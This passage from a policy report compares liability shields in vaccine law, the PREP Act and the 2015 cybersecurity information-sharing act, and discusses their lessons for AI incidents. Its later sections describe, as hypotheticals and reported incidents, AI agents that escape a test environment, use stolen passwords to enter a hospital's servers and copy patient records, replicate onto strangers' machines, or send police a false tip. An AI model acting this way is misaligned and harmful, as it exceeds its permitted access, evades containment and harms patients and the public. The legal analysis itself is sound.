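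HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026. The programme had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, with the rest pending. It had paid out $5.67 billion, about $650 million of it to lawyers. For vaccines distributed from 2006 to 2024, it compensated about two petitions per million doses, although HRSA's summary gives the figure as one. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so these totals do not measure how often vaccines cause harm.

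The fund now mainly serves adults. Flu vaccines, which the programme has covered since 2005, account for more than 60% of all compensated petitions. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, found that only 6% of recent petitions involved children. About 85% of the petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 led to compensation.

The process is much slower than Congress intended. HRSA says a typical petition takes two to three years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), and annual filings had risen by 62% in ten years.

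### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 in the following month. After a special master rejected her parents' petition, they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

The 1986 act protects vaccine makers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. In the case, the court had to decide whether a side effect counts as unavoidable if a safer design would have prevented it.

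The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the act bars all such design claims. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different vaccine could avoid any given side effect, so the word "unavoidable" makes sense only if the existing design is taken as given. Product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, warnings and design, and Congress had mentioned only the first two. Scalia also relied on the bargain behind the act, writing that taxing makers to pay for compensation while leaving them exposed to design claims "would hardly coax manufacturers back into the market". Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but thought the question was close on the wording alone. He gave more weight to the health department's view that experts, not juries, should judge whether a vaccine is safe enough.

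Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that the majority had made 13 words of the provision redundant. In her reading, a maker had to show in each case that no feasible design would have avoided the injury without making the vaccine less useful or more expensive.

Sotomayor worried more that nobody would now press makers to improve their vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but does not require the best available design. Competition was also weak, because most routine childhood vaccines had only one or two makers. Scalia answered that the act directs the health secretary to promote safer vaccines, requires makers to report side effects, and leaves the FDA free to withdraw a licence. She replied that none of this legally requires makers to redesign their vaccines.

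According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the trial judge found that Congress meant makers to improve their vaccines while remaining protected from design claims. That is plausible for a firm that fears a new version will be used as evidence against the old one, but immunity gives a firm no reason to pay for the research.

### Supply and safety since 1986

Lederle, and then Wyeth, kept making DTP until 1998. Companies have since introduced vaccines against chickenpox, rotavirus and the cancer-causing virus HPV, all of which the programme now covers. This fits the claim that the liability shield stabilised the market, but the government also began buying many more childhood vaccines in the 1990s, and a guaranteed buyer attracts investment too. Even with the shield, several childhood vaccines ran short in 2001 and 2002, and few new competitors entered the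 market.

Some vaccine designs did improve. The old DTP vaccine contained whole killed pertussis bacteria. Its replacement, DTaP, uses purified parts of the bacteria and causes fewer reactions. Doctors also switched from the live oral polio vaccine, which in rare cases causes polio, to an injected vaccine that cannot cause it. HRSA records show that neither older vaccine was distributed in the United States from 2006 to 2024.

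These improvements are weak evidence against Sotomayor's worry. Both came before the 2011 ruling, when makers could not be sure they were immune from design claims. Georgia's supreme court allowed such a claim as late as 2008. Public health officials had also recommended both changes, which gave makers a commercial reason to supply the newer products. To test her prediction, researchers would have to compare how quickly makers improved existing vaccines before and after 2011, and account for demands from regulators and buyers.

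### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. Most first filed a petition with the compensation programme, and a growing number of petitioners leave it once the 240 days have passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who started and then withdrew about 320 cases. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that people who had missed the programme's filing deadline could not sue Merck either. The research service lists possible reforms, including appointing more special masters, setting a longer deadline, and no longer paying the legal fees of petitioners who leave early.

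The injury table has become a political issue because the health secretary can change it by regulation. In January 2021 the government issued a rule to remove shoulder injuries from the table, then rescinded it. News reports have since speculated that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, might add autism. Opponents could challenge such a rule in court. Special masters rejected the link between vaccines and autism in the cases they had decided by 2011.

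A rough calculation in Orenstein's presentation puts the cost of paying $100,000 to each of 5.4 million autistic Americans at $540 billion, more than 100 times what the fund holds. Removing a vaccine from the table would end its maker's liability shield as well as its coverage under the compensation scheme.

In October 2026 Kennedy announced another initiative on vaccine injuries. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. These measures do not change the liability shield, but more reports could lead to more petitions.

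### What injured people received in return

The 1976 law left injured people with most of what a lawsuit against the vaccine's maker would have offered. They could seek full compensation under state law from the federal government, which could not go bankrupt. They lost the chance of a jury trial and punitive damages, which are not available in injury claims against the government. They also had to submit a claim to the government and wait before suing.

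The 1986 act made larger changes on both sides. The fund pays for medical care, rehabilitation and lost earnings without proof of fault, and it usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the petition fails. But it limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 and pays the same amount for a death. Congress has not raised either amount since 1986. Petitioners also give up the power to demand a maker's internal documents, which in an ordinary lawsuit can reveal what the company knew about a danger. Most petitioners seem to find the exchange acceptable. In its 2010 brief to the Supreme Court in the Bruesewitz case, the government said that 99.8% of successful petitioners had taken the money rather than sue.

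People whose petitions fail get much less from the arrangement. They can still sue over a manufacturing fault or, in some cases, a poor warning, but no longer over the vaccine's design. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents filed their petition in 1995 and lost their last appeal in 2011. The programme had awarded $126,800 for their legal fees and costs but nothing for her care.

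## The PREP Act and the covid-19 pandemic

In 1976 vaccine makers kept their vaccine in bulk for weeks while Congress wrote a law to protect them from lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, lets the health secretary grant protection within days of an outbreak, or before one starts. This protection bars almost all lawsuits over the drugs, vaccines and equipment used in the response. People who are seriously injured can apply to a government compensation programme instead.

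Congress passed the act after the anthrax letters of 2001, when officials also feared an influenza pandemic. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a report from the health policy research organisation KFF, there was concern that companies would hesitate to make emergency products because of the liability. The act covered the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine, of which Americans received about 90 million doses. The covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test of the act, with more than 670 million vaccine doses given by May 2023.

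### How the immunity starts and ends

The secretary first has to determine that a disease or other threat to health is a public health emergency or has a credible risk of becoming one. The secretary then publishes a declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, recommending particular products and stating that the immunity applies to them. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6d* of the U.S. Code requires the declaration to specify the threat, the dates, and who may receive the products and where. The declaration can also limit the immunity to products distributed in a certain way, such as under a federal contract.

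The secretary has to explain the decision to Congress within 30 days, but no federal or state court may review it. While the declaration is in force, states cannot impose conflicting rules on the products. The secretary can amend a declaration at any time, but cannot retroactively withdraw protection for products that people have already used.

A declaration can be very narrow. In May 2026 the Andes virus, which mostly spreads from rodents but sometimes between people, broke out on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. The United States flew 18 passengers home on 10 and 11 May. By 22 May the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had filed a declaration for one antiviral drug, favipiravir. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) limited the immunity to voluntary treatment, under an approved research protocol, of people who might have caught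 the virus on the ship and their close contacts. The protection ran until 18 July, plus a month for returning unused stock.

The covid declaration has been much broader and longer. Alex Azar, then health secretary, issued it on 10 March 2020, and officials have since amended it twelve times. They extended it to telehealth providers, retired nurses and students, and to pharmacists giving flu shots and routine childhood vaccines. The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. But HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) found a credible risk of another emergency and moved the declaration's end date from 31 December 2024 to 31 December 2029.

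Separate declarations allow the FDA to authorise unapproved covid products for emergency use. These declarations will end on 26 December 2026 for medical devices and on 29 June 2027 for drugs and vaccines, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). The liability shield remains, according to Kyrylenko's *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (2026). But it covers only products with FDA approval, emergency authorisation or a research exemption, with a separate rule for some masks. A maker that never obtains full approval could therefore lose its protection for later sales.

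### Who and what the immunity covers

A defendant is immune if it meets four conditions:

- It is a covered person. This includes the federal government, manufacturers, distributors, people who run vaccination or treatment programmes, and those licensed to give the product.
- The product is a covered countermeasure, meaning a drug, vaccine, device or mask that fits both the act and the declaration.
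- The claim is for a loss. The act counts death, injury, fear of injury, property damage and interrupted business.
- The loss has a causal relationship with someone's receiving or using the product.

The first condition covers more than the company that sells the product. A manufacturer's suppliers and contractors count as manufacturers. A private firm that gives technical advice to a vaccination programme, or lends it a building, can count as a programme planner. Planners and health workers are protected only if the recipient belonged to the group named in the declaration, or if the planner or health worker could reasonably have believed that the recipient did. Manufacturers and distributors do not have to meet this requirement, since they cannot control who receives a dose.

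The second condition caused trouble at the start of the pandemic. Hospitals were running out of masks, and many of the available ones were respirators made for building sites and factories. These respirators are approved by a workplace safety institute, and the act didn't cover them without authorisation from the FDA. Congress added them on 18 March 2020, but only if they had emergency authorisation from the FDA. Nine days later it removed that requirement. The act had been written in advance for pandemics, but it missed one of the most urgently needed products because its drafters had defined the products it covered by which agency regulated them.

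Most of the disputes in court have been about the last condition, the causal link.

### The exception for wilful misconduct

People can sue a covered person only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The act defines wilful misconduct more narrowly than usual. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. A plaintiff has to prove all three, so showing negligence or recklessness is not enough.

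The plaintiff also needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one, under which a claim must only be more likely true than not. If the FDA regulates the conduct, a manufacturer cannot be liable for wilful misconduct unless the government has taken enforcement action and obtained a penalty, recall or similar remedy. An injured person who believes that a company hid test results may therefore have to wait for regulators to act first. Health workers and programme planners have a complete defence if they followed the secretary's guidance and the authorities learned of any relevant serious injury within seven days of its discovery.

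Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear these suits. The plaintiff must file a sworn complaint with medical records and a statement from a doctor who did not treat the patient. Three judges then decide whether the case can proceed. The plaintiff cannot demand the defendant's internal documents until the judges have ruled on a motion to dismiss.

A couple whose 14-year-old daughter died after a covid vaccination sued Pfizer, federal officials and a pediatrician's office. A single judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in summer 2026 because the act requires three judges to hear a motion to dismiss (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Vacates COVID Vaccine PREP Act Suit Dismissal As Violating Act*, 2026; Curley, *Pfizer COVID Vaccine Suit Needs 3-Judge Court, Panel Finds*, 2026). The ruling gives the parents another hearing but does not make wilful misconduct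 easier to prove.

### The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program

Before suing for wilful misconduct, an injured person must apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program and wait until it makes a decision or 240 days pass. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6e*, anyone the programme finds eligible must choose between compensation and a lawsuit. Congress pays for the programme out of general funds, so it costs manufacturers nothing, unlike the childhood vaccine fund.

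People have one year from receiving the product to file a claim, regardless of when symptoms appear or a doctor suspects a connection. They must show that the product directly caused a serious physical injury or death, using "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". The government can publish an injury table like the one for childhood vaccines, but KFF reports there is none for covid products. HHS staff decide each claim from the documents, without a hearing. The programme does not pay for a lawyer. A person whose claim fails can ask HHS to reconsider, but cannot appeal to a court.

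HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these figures for covid claims as of 1 June 2026:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Denied because medical records were missing | 2,944 |
| Denied because the claim was late | 2,633 |
| Denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied because the product was not covered or not specified | 264 |
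| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

The programme has found about 1.5% of decided covid claims eligible for compensation, whereas, by KFF's count, the childhood fund has compensated 48% of decided petitions.

The low rate alone does not show that the programme is turning away people with real vaccine injuries. Covid vaccines were new and politically contested, and many claimants may have fallen ill for other reasons. But most of the denials were not based on medical evidence. The programme rejected more than a third of all the claims it decided because they missed the one-year deadline. Only 1,566 claims reached a finding on proof or injury, and about 7% of those succeeded.

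The programme was also far too small for a pandemic. GAO's *COVID-19* reports that it received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 claims related to covid by June 2024, when it had decided only a quarter of all the claims it had received.

Payments are usually small. The programme covers medical costs, lost earnings and death benefits, but not pain and suffering. KFF found that 60 of the 81 payments since 2010, across all emergencies, were less than $10,000. The largest was $5.9 million, for a rare clotting disorder after a covid vaccination.

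The programme also compensates far fewer kinds of loss than the immunity covers. It pays only for serious physical injury and death, but people with milder injuries and businesses that lose money because of a covered product cannot sue either. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI incidents, where many of the losses would be financial, most of the people affected would lose the right to sue without being compensated.

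Bills to change the programme have failed to advance. KFF describes one, last introduced in 2022–2023, that would have moved covid vaccines into the childhood fund. Another proposal would replace the programme with one that is funded in advance and starts automatically when the government declares an emergency.

### Nursing homes and the failure to act

Families of nursing-home residents who had died filed many of the early covid lawsuits. They typically alleged that a home had failed to isolate sick residents, supply protective equipment or provide adequate care. The homes replied that decisions about masks and tests related to the use of products covered by the act, so the families could sue only for wilful misconduct, and only in federal court in Washington, DC.

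This argument was difficult to make because the act covers losses that result from giving or using a product, and a resident who caught covid because nobody wore a mask was harmed by a product's absence. In December 2020, HHS gave the homes limited support. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS amended the declaration to say that withholding a product could be covered, for example when the product was scarce. HHS gave the example of a clinic with one dose of vaccine and two patients. If a nurse gives the dose to the more vulnerable patient, the other patient's loss relates to the use of that dose. That reasoning protects a deliberate choice about who gets a product first, but it does little for a home that had masks and didn't use them.

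The homes also tried to move the cases to federal court. A defendant usually cannot do this merely because it has a defence under federal law, but it can if Congress has replaced the state claim entirely with a federal one, which lawyers call complete pre-emption. In *Estate of Joseph Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings, LLC* (2021), a case about two nursing homes in New Jersey, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the PREP Act replaced state claims only for wilful misconduct. The families alleged negligence, so their cases belonged in state court. The judges left that court to decide whether the Act's immunity barred the claims.

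The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law centre at Harvard, noted that this was the first federal appeals ruling on the question and that the homes' reading would have been an unprecedented expansion of the act. HHS had tried to influence the outcome by asserting in its declaration that the pandemic response raised "substantial federal legal and policy issues", a phrase taken from the legal test for moving a case to federal court. This did not persuade the Third Circuit, and other appeals courts later agreed with its ruling. When the same nursing-home company tried again in another case, the Third Circuit rejected all three of the company's arguments for federal jurisdiction.

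The Maglioli appeal lasted until October 2021 and decided only which court would hear the families' cases. When the scope of an immunity is unclear, a defendant can still spend years paying lawyers. A developer that hesitated before shutting down its model could face the same dispute over whether immunity covers a failure to act as well as an action.

### Vaccination without consent

Other families sued because someone had vaccinated their child against their wishes. In Vermont, staff at a school clinic gave a covid vaccine to a six-year-old whose father had told the school not to. The Vermont Supreme Court held in *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024) that the act barred all the family's state-law claims. The exception for wilful misconduct did not apply because the child had suffered no serious physical injury.

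A similar case in North Carolina ended differently. Tanner Smith, 14, told workers at a school clinic that he did not want the vaccine, and he had no signed consent form. When the clinic could not reach his mother, one worker told another to "give it to him anyway", according to the family's account in ABC News' *North Carolina justices decide family can sue over unwanted COVID-19 shot*. He and his mother, Emily Happel, sued the school board and the doctors' organisation that helped run the clinic, alleging battery (unlawful physical contact) and violations of their rights under the state constitution.

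Two lower courts dismissed all the claims. In the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025), the justices agreed that the act barred the battery claim but allowed the constitutional claims to proceed. Two justices dissented. Justice Phil Berger agreed with the result but objected, in a separate opinion quoted in Carolina Journal's *Split NC Supreme Court permits teen's forced COVID vaccination suit*, that the act seems to protect even intentional wrongs as long as nobody dies or suffers serious physical injury. He doubted that immunity should apply when someone gives a product unlawfully. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* lists the case as ongoing.

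Congress probably did not have such cases in mind in 2005. It wanted to protect people who make honest mistakes in a hurry, but the exception it wrote depends on how severe the injury is as well as on what the defendant did. The immunity therefore also covers deliberate wrongs that cause little physical harm.

### Suits against vaccine makers

Vaccine makers have won nearly every case against them. Texas sued Pfizer in 2023 under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company had exaggerated how well its vaccine worked. The state sought penalties and had not been injured by a vaccine, so it was debatable whether it was claiming for a loss. A federal judge nevertheless dismissed the suit in a two-page order on 30 December, *Texas v. Pfizer* (2024), holding that Pfizer was immune, that federal law displaced the state's claims, and that the company's statements were not connected to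 trade or a consumer transaction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Pfizer Inc* (2025) lists the state's appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, has asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

If the ruling stands, an immunity worded like this one could block a claim such as California's against OpenAI, which also concerns what a company told the public. But the Texas order contains very little reasoning and rests on several grounds, so an appeals court could uphold it without deciding how far the immunity reaches.

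The act can also override a company's own promises. Brianne Dressen took part in a trial of AstraZeneca's covid vaccine in 2020 and says it injured her. She sued for breach of contract, arguing that the company had agreed in her consent form to pay for the treatment of such injuries. The trial court let her case proceed, but in July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Harris Hartz (2026), holding that the act's immunity covered her contract claim. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug companies, welcomed the result in *Tenth Circuit Holds That PREP Act Preempts Vaccine Breach of Contract Claim* and called the trial court's decision the only one in the country to have allowed any kind of claim against a vaccine manufacturer.

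This gives companies great certainty, but it may discourage people from volunteering for trials. People volunteer partly because of what the consent form offers them, and they may be less willing if they can't hold the company to it. A law that released AI developers from their contracts during an incident would create the same problem. Hospitals and emergency services might be reluctant to depend on a model if its supplier could ignore its commitments when they mattered most.

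### Whether the immunity sped up supply

Defending itself against a lawsuit by Texas, Pfizer (2024) told the court that it had relied on the act's protections to develop a vaccine "in record time". Pfizer was arguing for its own immunity, and little independent evidence is available to test its claim.

The immunity's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because the government offered vaccine makers several things at once. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to accelerate covid vaccines, paid for research and factories and promised to buy doses. Moderna received up to $483 million for development in April 2020. Pfizer took no federal development money, but in July the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The immunity also covered every manufacturer in the country from the beginning, so there was no unprotected American company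 for comparison.

The contrast with 1976 is the best argument that the immunity helped. This time vaccine makers did not have to wait for Congress or their insurers. The declaration came out on 10 March 2020, before the first American volunteer received an experimental covid vaccine, and liability never became a public obstacle to the vaccination campaign. Companies might have gone ahead without immunity because so much money was on offer, although in 1976 they also had a guaranteed buyer and still refused to work without insurance.

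Argentina's experience also suggests that the exact wording of an exception can matter to a company deciding whether to supply a product. In late 2020 its congress allowed the government to indemnify covid vaccine makers, but not for negligence. Pfizer and the government failed to reach an agreement. In July 2021 the president removed the negligence exception by decree, and both Moderna and Pfizer signed contracts that month. Vaccine was also easier to obtain by then, so the decree may not fully explain the contracts. They also suggest that an indemnity can be enough to secure supply, without taking away the injured person's right to sue.

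The declaration probably did more to speed up vaccination itself, though only partly through immunity. It also allowed pharmacists, and technicians working under them, to give covid vaccines even where state law did not. In a state that barred technicians from vaccinating, they needed this permission before protection from lawsuits could help them. HHS reports that most Americans who had covid vaccines and tests got them at a pharmacy, and that nearly 90% of the population lived within five miles of one in 2022.

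## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The covid declaration gave pharmacists permission to vaccinate and protection from lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives similar permission and protection to companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. A company can monitor its own systems and pass on evidence of an attack even if another law would normally forbid it, and nobody can sue it for doing so as long as it follows the act's rules.

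AI developers do something similar when they hand over logs to help others trace an agent. But the act does not protect anyone from lawsuits over the attack itself, and it gives little protection for other ways of containing an attack. Congress has let the act expire twice since September 2025, so there is some evidence of how companies behave without it.

### What companies may do, and on what conditions

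The main permissions are in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. They apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law", a phrase broad enough to override the wiretap and stored-communications laws that can stop a developer from sharing its logs. For a cybersecurity purpose, a private company may:

- monitor its own systems, including the information stored on them or passing through them
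- operate defensive measures on its own systems, such as software that blocks a known attack
- share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with other companies or the government, and receive them.

An organisation may also monitor or defend another organisation's systems, but only with the other's written consent. The act therefore does not help a developer whose agent has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' machines.

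The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) summarises the Act's definitions. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system. An indicator is information about such a threat, such as a method of exploiting a software flaw. A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

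A separate section, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), grants the immunity. It requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for monitoring systems, or for sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, if the company did so in accordance with the act. Unlike the PREP Act, it is a safe harbour and has no exception for wilful misconduct.

The most demanding condition requires a company, before sharing an indicator, to check for and remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can use software to do this. A company that overlooks a name has probably still complied, because the duty covers only what it knows at the time. Companies must also protect shared information from unauthorised access and follow any lawful restrictions set by whoever supplied it.

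Companies can share with one another through any channel, but the immunity covers sharing with the federal government only if they follow the process that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up under the act. A developer that phones a contact at another agency may have less protection than it expects.

The immunity is also narrower than the permissions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the act as protecting companies that take "protective actions", but the act's section on liability mentions only monitoring and sharing. If a company blocks an attack and cuts off an innocent customer by mistake, it can argue that the act authorised the block, but it has no explicit immunity. This is a serious limit for AI developers, since withdrawing a model or revoking access keys is much more like operating a defensive measure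 than sharing information.

### Competition law, regulators and public records

The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. A developer could therefore lend a rival a model to analyse an attack without breaking antitrust law. It could still face a negligence suit if the model destroyed someone's files, because the Act's immunity from other lawsuits does not cover assistance.

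The exemption would probably not cover the hypothetical agreement in *Deployment Corrections*, in which rivals promise not to release models above a certain size. Such a promise is not information about a threat, and it would be hard to describe as technical help.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the protections for information that companies give to the federal government. Companies that share it do not lose the confidentiality of their communications with their lawyers. Members of the public cannot obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators cannot use it in enforcement actions. Similar limits apply to state and local governments, although they may use the information to develop new rules on computer security.

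These limits would have given OpenAI little protection after the Hugging Face intrusion. The attorneys general who wrote to the company in August 2026 quoted its public posts, which the act does not cover. The act also restricts state regulators only when they use shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activity". A state could argue that breaking into other people's systems is not lawful, or it could get the same facts by demanding documents from the company.

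### Liability that remains

The act does not prevent the victim of an attack from suing the company that caused it or failed to stop it. If a developer tests an agent carelessly and the agent wipes a hospital's records, the developer can share every relevant log under the act and still owe the hospital damages. The immunity covers sharing the logs, so it does not stop the hospital from demanding the original logs as evidence.

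The act therefore protects a responsible developer much less than the childhood vaccine law or the PREP Act protects a vaccine maker. It also creates less moral hazard, because a developer gains no protection for poor testing by sharing information afterwards.

The act removes most of the legal risk that an uninvolved developer faces in passing on a warning. It also states that it creates no duty to share information, or to warn others or act after receiving it. Without that provision, companies might have refused to join a sharing scheme, fearing that any unread alert could later support a claim that they had known about an attack and ignored it. The provision does not remove any common-law duty to act that a developer responsible for the incident has.

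### Which parts of an agent's log would qualify

Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has left a test environment and used an employee's stolen password to enter a hospital group's servers. The developer wants to send the agent's log to the hospital group and to other developers. The log contains far more than technical details of the attack, and only some of it fits the Act's definitions.

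| Part of the log | Would it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that exploited a flaw in the hospital's software | Yes | They show a method of attack. |
| Addresses of servers the agent used | Yes | Other companies can search their own records for the same addresses. |
| A rule the developer wrote to block the agent | Yes, as a defensive measure | It helps others to detect or stop the agent. |
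| The stolen username | Probably | It identifies an employee, but it is directly related to the attack. |
| Patient records the agent copied | No | A general description of what the agent took might qualify, but patients' names and diagnoses should come out. |
| Unrelated conversations with the developer's customers | No | They have no connection with the threat. |
| The agent's written reasoning | In part | A passage about getting past a password check describes a method of attack. A passage about wanting a higher test score may not. |
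| Staff messages about earlier warnings | Mostly no | They concern the developer's conduct, apart from any technical details of the attack. |

The act does not limit otherwise lawful activity, so the developer may still be free to share material that does not qualify, but it would have to rely on its contracts and ordinary privacy law. The agent's reasoning is the most awkward case because it could help other developers recognise the same behaviour in their own models, yet much of it may fall outside a definition written for conventional attacks.

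Some AI incidents fall outside the act. When an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, it used an ordinary web form and did not obviously threaten the security of any computer system. The act would also be a poor fit for logs showing that someone had used a chatbot to design a pathogen.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. He thinks the act's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

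The act was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they discovered that they were investigating the same agents. The name of the OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records would almost certainly have counted as an indicator, so Hugging Face could have shared it without risking a lawsuit. A gap in the law is therefore unlikely to explain the delay.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

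The government's main system for exchanging this information is Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, runs it. Participation is free and voluntary. A company connects a server to the system, which passes indicators between participants' machines in real time and conceals who supplied them.

DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures for participation and for the number of indicators and defensive measures shared:

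| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of information fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and then recovered, with each change largely due to one contributor. A federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing in 2022. The reason was "unspecified security concerns", according to an earlier audit quoted by The Record. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the information available to all participants that year.

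The auditors attributed the loss of participants partly to the agency's failure to recruit and retain them. Agency officials said that companies and government bodies struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry. Many commercial security products did not properly support the file format, which made the shared information harder to use. An audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already found limited progress in improving the quality of the shared information.

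Companies had the same immunity throughout these years, so a loss of legal protection cannot explain the fall after 2020. Immunity was evidently not enough to keep companies in a system that many found hard to use, though participation might have been even lower without it. The figures also leave out information that companies share privately, through industry groups or by email, which the act protects too.

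The inspector general's office asked 135 participants about the system, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those it interviewed found the system useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

It is also unclear how much the act contributed to the system's creation. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* credits the act with leading to automated sharing tools and says that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information. But the Congressional Research Service notes that DHS was working on the system under other powers before the act passed.

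Supporters of the act also cite the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into American telecommunications networks. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley Rein, argues that the act enabled a stronger response. It quotes an FBI official who said telephone companies helped contain the hackers by inviting the bureau's technical teams into their networks. The quotation is good evidence that cooperation helped, but it does not mention the act, and the companies had strong reasons of their own to accept help.

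Congress has since passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could similarly require security firms, cloud providers or hospitals to share threat indicators. The 2022 law serves a different purpose from the 2015 one, because an incident report describes an attack that has already happened, while a threat indicator may help others stop future attacks.

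### The privacy objection

When Congress debated the act in 2015, a main worry was that companies would give the government personal information about their customers. The worry has some basis in the text. The act overrides other privacy laws and lets companies keep personal details that are directly related to a threat. People whose information a company shares under the act cannot sue and may never find out. State and local authorities may use what they receive for certain law enforcement purposes.

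The Act's privacy safeguards seem to have worked. The inspectors general of seven federal bodies reviewed sharing in 2023 and 2024 and found no case in which anyone had passed on personal information unrelated to a threat. They also knew of no harm to anyone's privacy. The Automated Indicator Sharing program uses software to search for personal details and sends possible matches to a human reviewer. DHS and the Justice Department updated their privacy guidelines in April 2025.

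This record is reassuring about the government's system but less informative about private exchanges between companies, which the inspectors did not examine. Some findings also rest on what agency officials told the auditors. An absence of complaints is weak evidence when people do not know that a company has shared their information.

The record is even harder to apply to AI. A typical indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, contains little or nothing about innocent people. An AI agent's log can include private emails, medical records and long conversations, with the evidence of an attack scattered among them. Software that reliably removes telephone numbers may miss a description that identifies someone without naming them. The act requires a company to remove only what it knows to be personal, so a developer sharing thousands of pages in a hurry could leave in a lot of personal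 information and still claim immunity.

### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

The act has a sunset clause, so it expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Since then, Congress has passed only short extensions, each as part of a bill to fund the government.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expired. |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress and the president renewed it until 30 January 2026. |
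| 30 January 2026 | It expired again. |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signed a renewal until 30 September 2026. |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it until 11 December 2026, before it could expire. |

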